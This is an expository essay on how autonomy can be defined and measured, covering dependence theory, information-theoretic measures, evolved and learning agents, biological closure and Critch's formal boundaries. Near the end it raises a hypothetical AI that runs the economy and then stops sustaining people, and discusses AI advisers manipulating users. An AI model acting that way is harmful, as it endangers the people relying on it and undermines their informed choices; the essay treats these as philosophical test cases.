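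They apply this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. When both cooperate, each depends on the other, who could have gained by defecting. Neither depends on the other if both defect, but both are worse off. This version includes B's temptation to refuse, which a list of who can do what leaves out.

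### Where an agent's goals come from

None of these definitions requires an agent to choose its goals. d'Inverno and Luck point out that a pocket calculator would count as autonomous, because it has all the actions and resources it needs to add numbers. In their own scheme, anything that can act is an object, an object with goals is an agent, and an agent is autonomous only if it also has motivations, from which it generates goals. We can ascribe the goal of adding to the calculator, but it has no motivations, so it is not autonomous.

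Conte and Castelfranchi took a similar view in a 1995 book. According to *Bounded autonomy* (2007), they held that an autonomous agent must be able to generate new goals as means to the goals it already has, but that no autonomous agent is self-sufficient, "except for heavenly beings". An agent can therefore depend on others and still be autonomous, though dependence limits its autonomy. This is much closer to ordinary usage than Sichman's definition, although both belong to dependence theory. The requirement to generate new goals may still be too easy to satisfy. A route planner that sets itself the goal of reaching the motorway has generated a new goal, even though the driver chose the destination.

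Castelfranchi's 1995 paper distinguishes executive from motivational autonomy and also covers autonomy from stimuli. Roughly, an agent has autonomy from stimuli if its own beliefs and goals determine how it responds to what it perceives. A robot that rolls into the kitchen whenever its sensor detects smoke lacks this autonomy, while a person who smells smoke, concludes that a neighbour is grilling and goes back to her book has it.

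In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi use differences in what one agent delegates to another to specify levels of autonomy, which can change with the situation. A cook who must boil rice at seven has less executive autonomy, or say over means, than one whose employer only wants dinner on the table. Both cooks may lack motivational autonomy with respect to dinner if neither has any say in whether to make it.

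In Castelfranchi's account, a "double filter" protects an agent's motivational autonomy by giving it control over its beliefs and goals. Suppose B tells A that there will be no fuel tomorrow. A accepts this only if it finds the claim relevant and credible. It then buys fuel only if doing so serves a goal it already has. B can pay A to buy fuel, or to say that it expects a shortage, but promises and threats can't make A believe in one. In general, others can change what A wants only indirectly, by changing what it believes.

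The filters protect well against orders and bribes but less well against lies. If B lies convincingly, A will buy the fuel for its own reasons, and both filters will have worked as designed. So Castelfranchi's agent still faces the problem of manipulation that troubled Frankfurt.

The filters cover how an agent acquires its goals, which the core definitions leave out. The 2022 paper lists giving an agent a new goal that it can't achieve alone as one way to make it dependent. If B offers A a free hot dinner every day for a week, A may start to want hot food. A is still autonomous for the goal of having a meal, since it has its bread and cheese, but it is dependent for the goal of having a hot one. Under the core definitions, A has this new dependence however it acquired the goal. Whether B has reduced A's autonomy in any deeper sense depends on how she led A to want hot food, which a list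 of resources doesn't show.

### Joining a group

Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that belonging to a group or organisation can make an agent both more and less autonomous. Membership limits what the agent may do, but it can also provide powers and resources that the agent didn't have before. For example, an agent that joins a cooperative with its own store of fuel might gain access to the fuel but have to follow the cooperative's rules.

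Schillo and Fischer (2004), in *A Taxonomy of Autonomy in Multiagent Organisation*, explain why no single answer is possible. Drawing on Castelfranchi, they list several things for which an agent can depend on others: information and its interpretation, planning, motives and goals, resources, and authority, meaning permission to act. Organisations create further dependences. A member may rely on a representative, who can make commitments on its behalf that it doesn't control. The rules may also require a member to give notice or pay a fee before leaving, or not allow it to leave at all. So A may gain fuel but lose the right to decide when it cooks, and the taxonomy has no measure for comparing the gain with the loss.

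Even the gain in fuel depends on whether we count the store among the resources A controls. If we do, joining makes A resource-autonomous for a hot meal. If the store belongs to the other members, A has only exchanged one supplier for another. Castelfranchi and Falcone include access and friendly relations among an agent's external resources, which supports counting the store as A's, but A has at best a weak claim to it if the others can expel A at will. The argument is safest where the group gives A something it can keep after leaving. For example, if the cooperative teaches A to make charcoal, A can leave the next day more self-sufficient than when it arrived.

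### Adding trust

A seller can have fuel and still not hand it over. The 2022 paper therefore adds trust to the network of dependence relations. If A believes that it depends on B, it already believes that B is able to help, which is half of trust. The other half is the belief that B is willing. The model gives each agent a degree of ability and a degree of willingness for a task, both between 0 and 1, and treats B as trustworthy if

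ability(B) > *σ* and willingness(B) > *ξ*,

where *σ* and *ξ* are high thresholds. B's willingness may result from her own dependence on A, so in the central case each side needs the other and also trusts it.

This brings the theory closer to security, because the model now allows for both incompetence and refusal. But it tests each helper separately, so A can trust one helper and reject several who would be more reliable together. Suppose both thresholds are 0.8, and treat the two degrees as independent probabilities. A seller who scores 0.85 on each passes, and she delivers with probability 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. Three sellers who score 0.75 on each all fail, although each delivers with probability 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of the three delivers is about 92%.

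A's autonomy depends on its beliefs as well as on the facts. According to the 2022 paper, an agent doesn't really have a power unless it knows about it, so A can become more autonomous just by remembering the cheese in the cupboard. B can exploit this by telling A that the cheese has gone off, or that the other sellers water down their fuel. If A believes her, it will bargain as though it depended on her alone, whether or not it does.

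Trust doesn't remove the problem of domination, however. Willingness to help is a single number, the same whether B likes A, wants her wall mended, or expects A's vote in return. A kind master who feeds his slave every day would score very high, because the model doesn't represent what he could demand or what stops him from demanding it.

It also assumes that agents can learn a good deal about one another. The version that d'Inverno and Luck examined went further and gave all agents the same description of each agent's goals, plans, actions and resources. They object that an agent can only infer another autonomous agent's goals and plans from the other's behaviour. Sichman's later work allows these descriptions to be wrong and lets agents correct them, but someone still has to write down a goal and a plan before the definitions apply. Writing these down may be the hardest part when the agent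 is a bacterium or a program whose workings nobody understands. Measures of statistical independence start instead from a record of what the agent and its environment do.

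## Can independence from the environment be measured as autonomy?

An agent is statistically independent of its environment if the environment never helps to predict what the agent does next. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) quantified this idea in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*. They called their measure tentative, and were surprised that so few people had tried to measure autonomy when many disciplines treat it as a basic concept.

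### Uncertainty in bits

The measure uses entropy, which the engineer Claude Shannon made the basis of information theory in 1948. Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome. If each possible outcome *x* has probability p(*x*), the entropy of X in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(*x*) log₂ p(*x*).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. A coin with two heads has 0 bits. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) explains entropy with the same kind of example. The two-headed coin is the most important case here because anything that never varies has no entropy.

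Knowing one thing often reduces uncertainty about another. Write H(X | Y) for the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. The mutual information between X and Y is the reduction:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin in the next room and texts you the result. If her texts are always true, they contain 1 bit of information about the toss. If she types "heads" or "tails" at random, they contain none. Conditional mutual information is what Y adds for someone who already knows a third thing, Z:

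I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z).

If another friend has already phoned with the result, the text adds 0 bits, even though it is true. All these quantities describe correlations, so by themselves they don't show what caused what.

### Who gets the credit?

Suppose time passes in steps. Let S be the system's present state, E the environment's present state, and S′ the system's next state. In its simplest form, the 2008 measure is

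A = H(S′ | E) − H(S′ | E, S).

Here A is a number, not an agent. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, identifies two ideas behind it, non-heteronomy and self-determination. Non-heteronomy requires that the environment's state not fully determine the system's next state, S′. The first term measures this, because it is large when the environment's state alone leaves S′ uncertain. Self-determination requires that the system's own state help determine S′. The second term is small when also knowing the system's state removes the remaining uncertainty. A is the first term minus the second, so it is high only when the environment's state leaves S′ uncertain and the system's state removes much of that uncertainty. It equals I(S′; S | E), the information that the system's state adds about S′ once the environment's state is known.

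Two related quantities help to interpret A:

- A* = I(S′; S) is how well the system's present state predicts its next one when we ignore the environment.
- J = I(S′; E | S) is the information that flows in, meaning what the environment adds for someone who already knows the system's state.

When J is zero, researchers call the system informationally closed. Loosely speaking, we can then describe it without mentioning the environment it is part of, according to *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014). Krakauer and colleagues warn that the system may still depend causally on its environment, because closure only means that anyone who knows the system's state can already predict whatever the environment contributes.

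The quantities satisfy an identity:

A* + J = A + I(S′; E).

Both sides equal I(S′; S, E), the information that the system and the environment together provide about the next state. The left side counts everything the system provides, then whatever the environment adds. The right side counts the environment first, then whatever the system adds. When their information overlaps, the shared part is attributed to whichever is counted first, making it seem more informative.

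The choice between A and A* depends on whether we consider the system or its environment first when explaining the system's behavior. Bertschinger and colleagues recommend A when the system can't influence its environment at all, and A* when it has full control over it. If each influences the other, we can't tell from the correlations alone which of them is responsible. Their recommendation of A also excludes cases where the system and its environment act only in combination.

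### Five one-bit systems

The following very small systems show what the numbers mean. Each has a single bit, and so does its environment. Every bit is equally likely to start as 0 or 1. In the first four cases, the environment's bit is set by a new fair coin toss at every step. In the fifth, the environment's bit never changes, and we consider the system after it has had one step to copy that bit.

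| System | Next state | A | A* | J | I(S′; E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | Whatever the environment's bit is | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin flipper | Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Isolated toggler | The opposite of its own bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | 1 if its own bit and the environment's differ, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copier of a frozen bit | Whatever the environment's bit is | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

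The copier's score is what most people would expect. Like a puppet, it does whatever its surroundings dictate, so A is 0.

The coin flipper is completely independent of its environment. Nothing outside helps to predict it, so J is 0. But its own state doesn't help to predict it either, so the two terms of A are both 1 and cancel. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore don't define autonomy as statistical independence alone. This improves on the everyday intuition, because a man who did everything at random would be free of outside influence without governing himself.

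The toggler is harder to accept. It only blinks, yet it scores 1 on A, the highest score possible for a system with one bit. By this measure, a flashing bicycle lamp is about as autonomous as a one-bit system can be. So is a coin lying untouched on a table, since its next state is always the same as its present one, regardless of its surroundings. The toggler meets both conditions because the environment doesn't determine its next state and its own present state does. But it has no goals for its independence to serve, and it would go on blinking in the same way whatever happened around it.

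Even this top score depends on how we describe the system. If we knew that the lamp was on at noon and flashed once a second, we could predict its state at any later moment, so H(S′) and A would both be 0. The lamp scores 1 bit because we don't know its starting state, or because a long record contains as many 0s as 1s. If we added a second lamp and treated the pair as one system, the score would rise to 2 bits, although neither lamp affects the other.

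Krakauer and colleagues prove that A and A* can only rise or stay the same when we count more of the surroundings as part of the system. The copier alone scores 0, but the copier and the coin it copies score 1 together, because the present toss settles half of the pair's next state from within. A puppet and puppeteer together would similarly be more autonomous than the puppet. Someone must therefore draw the boundary between system and environment before the measure can be applied. In an earlier working paper, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledged that this "seemingly innocent" distinction raises the question of who is responsible for an observed effect.

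The XOR system's next bit depends on its own bit and the environment's, and neither bit alone helps predict it. Suppose a driver is heading for either the coast or the mountains, which are in opposite directions from a junction, and a sign there shows whether the coast is to the left or the right. If both destinations are equally likely, and the sign is equally likely to point either way, someone who knows only her destination or sees only the sign can't predict her turn, but someone who knows both can predict it with certainty.

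Sensible behaviour generally works this way, since what people do depends on both what they see and what they want. The driver's A is 1 bit and her A* is 0. Her J is also 1 bit, because the sign provides information she didn't have. An agent can therefore have the highest possible A while being completely open to its environment, so A doesn't measure freedom from outside influence.

Bertschinger and colleagues call such interactions synergetic and consider them a problem for their measure, because we can't attribute the result to the system or the environment alone. They are right that we can't, but we may be wrong to look for such an attribution. The sign and the destination together made the driver turn left, just as length and width together give a field its area.

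The copier of a frozen bit shows how far the two measures can diverge. It scores 0 on A because knowing the environment's bit leaves no uncertainty about the system's next bit, and 1 on A* because its own bit predicts its next one perfectly. The scores stay the same if the system instead keeps its own bit for ever and the environment copies it. After the first step, both cases produce the same record, with two bits that always match and never change, so further observation can't show whether the system is copying the environment or the environment is copying the system.

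### A supply that never fails

To find out which bit leads, we have to change one and see whether the other follows. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore also define a causal version of their measure, which requires knowing how the system and the environment affect each other. The results of observation and intervention differ even more when something in the environment never varies.

Suppose the toggler is a lamp that runs on mains electricity, and let P be the state of the mains. If the power never fails, P has no entropy. Mutual information can't be greater than the entropy of either variable, so

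J = I(S′; P | S) ≤ H(P) = 0.

The lamp scores 1 on A, 1 on A* and 0 on J, the same scores it would get if it needed no electricity. Its need for electricity can add at most H(P) to J, and H(P) shrinks as the supply becomes more reliable. If the power failed in 1% of steps, H(P) would be about 0.08 bits.

A low J can't show whether an agent is self-sufficient or just well supplied. A diabetic who has had insulin every day for thirty years may look the same in the record as someone whose body makes its own. The fortress with full granaries and the trading city with a dozen ports could both have a J of nearly 0 for food. Dependence theory has the reverse problem, because it counts an agent as dependent however reliable its suppliers are.

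Now suppose an experimenter cuts the power in a random half of the steps, and the lamp goes dark whenever she does. Count "dark" as 0, and suppose she also sets the lamp's starting bit at random. With the power on, the lamp toggles, so someone who knows only P has 1 bit of uncertainty about it. With the power off, that person has none. H(S′ | P) is therefore 0.5 on average. Someone who also knows the lamp's present state can predict the next one exactly, so

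A = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

J also rises from 0 to 0.5, and the lamp turns out to be only half as autonomous as it seemed. If the lamp is lit, it will be dark at the next step whether or not the power is on, so P adds no information. If it is dark, its next state depends entirely on P, which adds 1 bit.

The figure of 0.5 depends on how often she cuts the power, and there is no obviously correct frequency. It also depends on her having thought to cut the power at all. Somebody who varied only the temperature of the garage could conclude that the lamp needed nothing from outside. Interventions reveal dependence only on what the experimenter varies, and nobody can vary everything.

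The power of the kind master from the theory of domination doesn't show up in a record of what happened, and neither does dependence on the mains. He never gives an order, so his orders have no entropy and provide no information about what his slave does. If we imagine him giving orders at random and her obeying them, we can detect his power over her. Measures based on intervention therefore take unused power into account, as do theories on which such power can take away freedom. But the master and the mains could get the same score, so these measures don't distinguish domination from dependence on things.

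### Is a memory one's own?

Agents often act on information that they received earlier. For example, a two-bit system might, at each step, move its first bit into its second and then copy the environment's new coin toss into the first. Someone who knows only the latest toss can predict the first bit but not the second, so A is 1, and the system seems to determine half of what it does next. Someone who knows the last two tosses can predict both bits, so A is 0. The system is the same in both calculations, and A differs only because the second calculation includes an earlier toss.

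The original measure conditions on the history of the environment, so it matters how much history is included. In a 2009 research report for the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, Bertschinger described a close relationship between autonomy and memory. Whatever an agent has learned and kept counts as its own if the history is short, but less of it counts as the history gets longer.

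Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, suspects that when enough history is taken into account, the measure may capture only random noise from inside the system. Applied to people, this would have the odd result that a woman who chose her career by tossing a coin in private, and then stuck to it, would keep some autonomy, but would lose it if she had chosen the same career after listening to a good teacher. Albantakis accepts that discounting memory may make sense for some purposes, but thinks it shouldn't be discounted altogether, because memory frees a system from its immediate circumstances.

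That seems right, but it brings back the problem of manipulation. If we include only a short history, a wish that a hypnotist implanted last year counts as his victim's own. If the history is long enough to rule out that wish, it also rules out her schooling and her native language. No length of history separates manipulation from upbringing, because the difference between them doesn't depend on how long ago they happened.

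### Agents that evolved to follow a path

Albantakis tested these measures on artificial agents whose workings she knew completely. Each agent had a tiny network of on–off units: sensors, up to four hidden units, and three motor units that moved it. The agents had to follow a path on which symbols marked left and right turns. They reproduced with random mutations over many generations, and those that followed the path better had more offspring.

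The task had three versions, with 50 separate evolutionary runs of each. In one, the symbols for left and right never changed. In another, the two symbols could swap meanings from one trial to the next, so an agent did best if it worked out the current code and remembered it. The last version used four symbols whose meanings varied. Albantakis took one agent from the end of each run and analysed those that completed every path. She calculated A using the agents' last four sensor readings in place of the environment.

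| Task | Agents that completed every path | Average number of connected hidden units | A, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two symbols, fixed meanings | 50 of 50 | 1.9 | About 0 |
| Two symbols, changing meanings | 31 of 50 | 3.4 | About 1 |
| Four symbols, changing meanings | 16 of 50 | 3.4 | About 1 |

The extra bit is probably the agent's memory of the current code. If so, an agent in the second task is like the driver at the junction, because the symbol and the stored code together determine which way it turns. But the code came from the environment, and Albantakis expects the bit might disappear if she included more past readings. The third task should perhaps have required more memory, but none of the successful agents used both sensors that read the task's symbols, and two of the sixteen used neither.

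Within each task, A hardly varied from agent to agent, so it seemed to measure what the task required rather than anything about a particular agent. Albantakis then calculated a causal version by setting the units to every possible state instead of using only the states that occurred. These scores varied considerably among agents that did the same task equally well, though the two versions were correlated (r = .70).

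She also estimated how much the hidden units contributed to causing each agent's movements. This didn't correlate with any of the other measures of autonomy. So even if an agent's inner states largely determine one another, its sensors may still mostly determine its movements. Both A and A* concern how much the inner states determine one another, but people who ask whether an agent is autonomous often mean to ask how much those states determine its movements.

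Albantakis concludes that two systems with identical behaviour can differ widely in autonomy, because it matters how a system produces its behaviour. Someone who thinks only behaviour counts could object that the causal scores include reactions to situations the agent never meets. But the only way to detect an agent's dependence on a power supply that never fails is to consider what would happen if it did, and the objection would rule that out too.

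The agents are a limited test because all their units were deterministic, so an agent's present state completely determined its next one. The second term of A was therefore 0 for every agent, and A measured only how unpredictable an agent was from its sensors. The experiment could not separate self-determination from randomness, which is the purpose of the second term.

### What happens to the score as an agent learns?

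In *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022) tracked the measures as agents learned by trial and error. In one experiment, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid. Food appeared in a corner and could vanish before the agent reached it. The agent gained 10 points for reaching the food and lost 1 for every move. Because the agent affected its environment by eating the food, A* was the more suitable measure. The team defined the agent's state as the corner or corners it was heading for.

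Both A and A* fell as the agent approached the best possible policy. When food was unlikely to vanish, the best policy was always to go after it, so the agent's destination eventually depended only on where the food was. Ingel and colleagues suggest that optimal behaviour is more restrictive and that worse behaviour leaves more room for autonomy. This is strange if autonomy is supposed to be an achievement, because a hungry agent that has learned to go to the food seems at least as good at governing itself as one that still goes the wrong way.

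The other experiment rewarded memory. An agent had to reproduce a repeating pattern of three symbols (2, 1, 1), but after each repetition, the next one had a fixed probability of being hidden. The researchers trained 30 agents at each of eleven probabilities from 0 to 1. Each agent had an artificial neural network with a memory, whose contents served as the agent's state. The agents couldn't affect the pattern, so A was the suitable measure.

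When the pattern was mostly visible, A made up a small part of the total information that the agent and its environment provided about the agent's next state. Its share rose almost steadily as the pattern was hidden more often, but A itself could still fall because the total was shrinking. An agent can therefore become more autonomous when A is measured as a share of the total, even as it becomes less autonomous in bits, and it isn't obvious which measure we should care about.

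To explain such results, Ingel and colleagues split the information into parts. Some of it is unique to the agent's state, some is unique to the environment's, some is shared because either state would provide it, and some is synergistic because it requires both. Then

A = unique to the agent + synergistic,

A* = unique to the agent + shared.

Among the five one-bit systems, the toggler's bit is unique, the XOR system's is synergistic, and the frozen copier's is shared. This is why A and A* give the same result for the toggler but different results for the XOR system and the frozen copier.

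Shared information correlated with success when the agent needed its memory. Over the course of training, the correlation was −.07 when the pattern was hidden 10% of the time and .92 when it was hidden 90% of the time. This makes sense, because an agent that can't see the pattern does well if its memory matches it. The researchers also replaced visible symbols with wrong ones a fifth of the time, and expected agents with more unique information to cope better. The correlation between unique information and performance on this test was .36 when the pattern was hidden 90% of the time, and slightly negative when it was mostly visible. This is rather weak evidence that the measure predicts robustness, since even a correlation of .36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation.

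Ingel and colleagues speculate that unique information might be a better measure of autonomy than A, because it excludes anything that also requires the environment. They leave the question open, and researchers still disagree about how to calculate the parts. But the five systems suggest that it would be a worse measure. Only the toggler has any unique information, so the blinking lamp would be the only system that counts as autonomous, while the driver at the junction would score 0 because she reads the sign.

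### The gliding bird

A gull gliding along a cliff raises a related objection. Without moving air, it would have to flap or come down. Suppose gusts come from the left or the right at random, and the gull tilts its wings to meet each one. Its wings are then a copier, with an A of 0 and a J of 1. A dead leaf that blows left or right with each gust gets the same scores, even though only the gull uses the wind to go where it wants.

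Recording the gull's position instead of its wing angle doesn't reveal the difference. If the gull flies perfectly, its distance from its course never varies, so that distance has no entropy, and A, A* and J are all 0. The better the gull controls a quantity, the less variation there is to measure. Intervention doesn't reveal the difference either. An experimenter who varied the gusts and the wing angle in a wind tunnel would still find that the latest gust determines the next angle.

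A defender of the measure could reply that we left the gull's destination, which governs its flight, out of its state. Suppose the gull may be heading for either of two ledges. If we include its destination, A rises to 1, because the wind doesn't reveal the destination and the gull keeps it from one step to the next. The leaf has no destination and stays at 0. This reply is reasonable, and it fits the idea that the gull is autonomous in where it goes rather than in how it tilts its wings. But the increase depends on the gull having more than one possible destination, not on its ability to reach any of them. A clumsy gull would get the same extra bit, and a skilful one that always returned to the same nest would not, because its destination would never vary.

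Some researchers measure influence in the other direction, from the agent to its environment. Ingel and colleagues describe one such measure, empowerment, which is the largest amount of information that an agent could send through its actions to its own later sensations. It roughly measures how much control the agent has over what it will perceive. An isolated toggler has no empowerment, because its actions don't affect what it senses. The gull has some, because tilting its wings changes what it feels next. An agent doesn't lose empowerment by sitting still, because the measure depends on what it could do. But empowerment doesn't depend on whose purposes the actions serve. A butler who serves his employer and has the keys to every room may have more empowerment than a guest who can do as she likes in only one.

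*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel et al., 2025) treats openness to the environment as a capacity in its own right. An agent's plasticity is how much its observations can influence its actions. Empowerment is the same measure in the other direction, how much the agent's actions can influence its observations. The paper proves that there is a tension between the two. For example, suppose a lamp always shows the colour of the last button an agent pressed, and the agent always presses the button that matches the lamp. Each responds perfectly to the other, but after the first press the colour never changes, so neither influences the other any more. To keep influencing the lamp, the agent must sometimes press a button that the lamp's colour didn't determine.

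On this view, an agent doesn't simply lose independence by responding to what it observes. The gull needs plasticity to respond to gusts and empowerment to stay on course, and an agent with neither would be much like the toggler. This describes the gull better than A does, but high scores for both capacities wouldn't show that it was flying well. A gull that responded to every gust with the wrong tilt would be just as responsive, and its mistakes would affect what it felt next just as strongly. To distinguish it from a gull that flies well, we would need to know what the responses are good for, such as keeping the bird in the air. Measures based on survival start from that question.

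## Can a boundary or the ability to survive define autonomy?

A gull needs moving air to glide, and it needs fish every day to stay alive. Its body breaks down continuously, and it has to rebuild itself from what it eats. Several definitions of autonomy start from this fact. Under these definitions, autonomy depends on whether an agent can maintain itself with what it takes from its environment, however much it takes.

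### A closed circle that needs food

The biologist Francisco Varela thought of an organism as a process that constitutes an identity, by which he meant a kind of unity or coherence rather than a fixed structure or a mind (Varela, 1997). He held that the steps of this process always form a circle whose main effect is to produce itself. He called this operational closure, and many biologists call it organisational closure.

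"Closed" here has a meaning close to its mathematical one and does not mean isolated. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* (Farnsworth, 2018) explains that a set is closed under an operation if applying the operation to its members produces only members of the set. Adding two whole numbers, for example, always gives a whole number. A bacterium is closed in a similar way because its working parts make the cell's working parts. Its ribosomes build proteins. Some of these proteins go into new ribosomes, some sit in the membrane and bring in sugar, and others make the fats from which the cell builds more membrane. The membrane keeps all these molecules close enough together to react.

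But they make them out of sugar and other raw materials from outside. If we sealed the membrane completely, the cell would run out of sugar and production would stop, so isolation would destroy the closure. In the three-place form, the cell is autonomous from its surroundings with respect to how it makes and arranges its parts, but it depends on its surroundings for sugar.

The philosopher Hans Jonas built his account of life on this combination in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A stone remains the same stone by keeping the same matter, but an organism preserves its form while replacing its matter, so its form is free of any particular batch of matter. It has this freedom, which Jonas called "needful freedom", only while new matter keeps arriving. Xenophanes treated having no needs as a perfection, but on Jonas's account a thing without needs couldn't have this kind of freedom. The argument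 shows at most that need is compatible with autonomy, because being free of particular molecules doesn't amount to choosing one's own course.

Biologists disagree about what counts as closed. For Farnsworth, the usual example is a whirlpool, because the interactions among its parts produce its form. A system that also makes its own parts, as a cell does but a whirlpool doesn't, is *autopoietic*, or self-producing. In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) list eight rival notions of closure and complain that people confuse closure with feedback loops, chemical cycles and self-organisation in general. They reserve the term for a circle of efficient causes, which presumably excludes whirlpools. An efficient cause is what makes a thing, as a builder makes a house, rather than the material it is made from.

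The stricter definition makes it important to distinguish working parts from raw materials, which isn't always easy. Some human enzymes work properly only with vitamin C, which our bodies can't produce. We are closed if vitamin C counts as a raw material, but not quite closed if it counts as a working part. In the second case, most other mammals are more nearly closed than we are because they make their own vitamin C, but nobody would conclude that they govern themselves better than we do.

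Closure also doesn't keep a system safe, since a drop of bleach kills a fully closed bacterium. Some definitions include this fragility. *Hybrid Life* (Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition of autonomy as a self-sustaining process that gives rise to an individual under precarious conditions.

Collier (2002), in *What is Autonomy?*, objects that early accounts of this kind made autonomous systems closed to information. For him, an autonomous system uses its own information to change itself and its surroundings in ways that help it survive, and it responds to stimuli from inside and outside. For example, when the gut bacterium *E. coli* runs out of glucose but finds lactose, a signal from outside prompts it to use instructions in its genes to make the enzymes that digest lactose. Collier treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so he doesn't have to choose between closed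 and open systems. His definition still depends on the word "own", and as the statistical measures showed, it is hard to say when information from outside becomes an agent's own.

### What a membrane does

Chris Lakin, who writes about boundaries on the forum LessWrong, starts from the membrane instead of the circle. In *What is autonomy?*, he defines an agent as autonomous if what is outside it doesn't control what is inside it. His example is also a bacterium. The membrane lets nutrients in and waste out through pores, and the bacterium stops being autonomous if the membrane dissolves. Lakin adds that complete autonomy is impossible.

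A good boundary can provide safety without distance. Someone who fears a neighbour can put a lock on the door or, like a recluse, move to another valley and give up company. Lakin argues that agents who can rely on their boundaries can live close together safely, and so can cooperate more. The idea is attractive because it offers some of the protection people want from independence while still letting them need other people.

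The mathematician Andrew Critch gave boundaries a formal definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). He divides the state of the world into four parts:

- V, the viscera, or the inside of the system;
- P, the passive boundary, through which the environment affects the inside (roughly, its senses);
- A, the active boundary, through which the inside affects the environment (roughly, its actions);
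- E, the environment.

P and A together are approximately a Markov blanket. In general, B is a Markov blanket between V and E if V and E are conditionally independent given B, meaning that someone who knows B learns nothing more about V from E. Suppose a man lives in a locked study and communicates only by letters pushed under the door. If we know his state of mind and what is on the doormat, looking into the street won't help us predict what he writes next.

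Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures the leakage in each direction. With a prime for the next moment, and I for conditional mutual information as before,

infiltration = I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P),

exfiltration = I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E).

Infiltration is the information the environment provides about the system's next inner state and action, beyond what the system's present state and senses already provide. Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction, from the system to the environment. Critch combines the values of each over time, for instance by averaging them.

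Suppose that at each step a gas is present or absent outside a bacterium with equal probability. If a receptor detects the gas and the interior responds one step later, infiltration is 0, because the gas affects the interior only through the receptor. If the membrane has a hole and the gas directly determines the interior's next state, infiltration is 1 bit. Infiltration improves on J, the information that flows in. J counted a road sign as an outside influence on a driver who was sensibly following it, but infiltration doesn't, provided the sign reaches her through her eyes.

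Critch also requires that the system keep itself going. He describes it by a decision rule, which takes the present state of V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next state of V and A. Since the rule doesn't use E, it can be perfectly accurate only if infiltration is zero. The system survives as long as the rule still describes it well, so it must not act in ways that destroy its own boundary, but it may open it. For example, two single-celled paramecia can exchange DNA without violating either one's boundary if each opens up according to its own decision rule.

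One commenter on Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) doubted that respect for boundaries is enough for ethics. A surgeon cuts through a patient's skin and does nothing wrong. Someone replied that the patient has consented, which fits Critch's treatment of the paramecia. In the commenter's other, harder case, an AI system runs the whole economy until people can no longer do so themselves, and then stops maintaining what keeps them alive. Everyone dies, although the AI hasn't entered anyone's boundary. The reply was that this would be theft if the AI had promised its support. But people would depend on that support just as much, and would still die without it, if the AI had promised nothing. Respect for boundaries therefore doesn't protect an agent from losing support it needs to survive.

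### What counts as control?

Both definitions use the word "control". Lakin doesn't explain it, and Critch relies on it to divide the boundary into A, the part that the viscera mainly control, and P, the part that the environment mainly controls. In a comment on Critch's post, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant suspected that some parts would seem to be controlled by both or by neither. Critch suggested using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join.

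This doesn't help when, for example, part of the boundary follows the XOR rule, so that we learn nothing about that part from V or E alone but can determine it from both. Whichever we count first adds 0 bits and whichever we count second adds 1, so each gets half a bit on average. This equal split gives no reason to put that part of the boundary in A rather than P. A handshake is a bit like this, since neither person's arm alone determines how their joined hands move.

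A bigger problem is that much of the control people worry about doesn't leak through the boundary. Lies, a hypnotist's instructions and any orders from the kind master all enter through the ears, like ordinary speech, so infiltration can be zero in all these cases. Infiltration also can't detect an outside influence that never varies, which was the earlier problem with steady supplies.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that our intuitions may not contain a coherent condition we could add to a definition of autonomy to rule out manipulation. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the action back to Bob's will rather than Ahmed's. Byrnes thinks this treats the will as a starting point with no causes of its own. But every will has causes, including upbringing,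 hormones and other people, and the better we can predict someone, the less sense it makes to treat their will as uncaused. He adds that whether we call an influence "counsel" or "manipulation" tends to depend on whether we like it.

Byrnes wants a definition that would keep an AI adviser from manipulating people, and he finds fault with several candidates:

- Compare what the person wants with what she would have wanted if the adviser had done nothing. This also counts plain facts as manipulation, since they can change what people want.
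- Require the adviser not to care what she ends up believing or wanting. This excludes good teachers, who care a great deal whether their pupils understand.
- Ask whether the adviser moves her towards or away from what she would conclude after unlimited reflection. Byrnes finds this worth considering, but sees no way to train it into the kind of AI he studies.

His argument is strong against anyone who requires a person's choices to begin with her, but weaker against Garnett, who asks whether the person would endorse an influence if she knew about it and can accept that her endorsement has causes. Even if the intuition is incoherent, a coherent definition may exist. Lakin's short definition needs one, because everything inside an agent was at some point shaped by something outside it.

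### Scrambling what an agent knows

The physicists Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, ask which of an agent's connections to its environment help it survive. Their example is a bird that hides food in a forest and remembers where. The test goes roughly like this:

1. Decide what counts as the system and what counts as the environment, and choose a period. Here the system is the bird, and the period is a year.
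2. Choose a measure of viability, meaning how well the system goes on existing.
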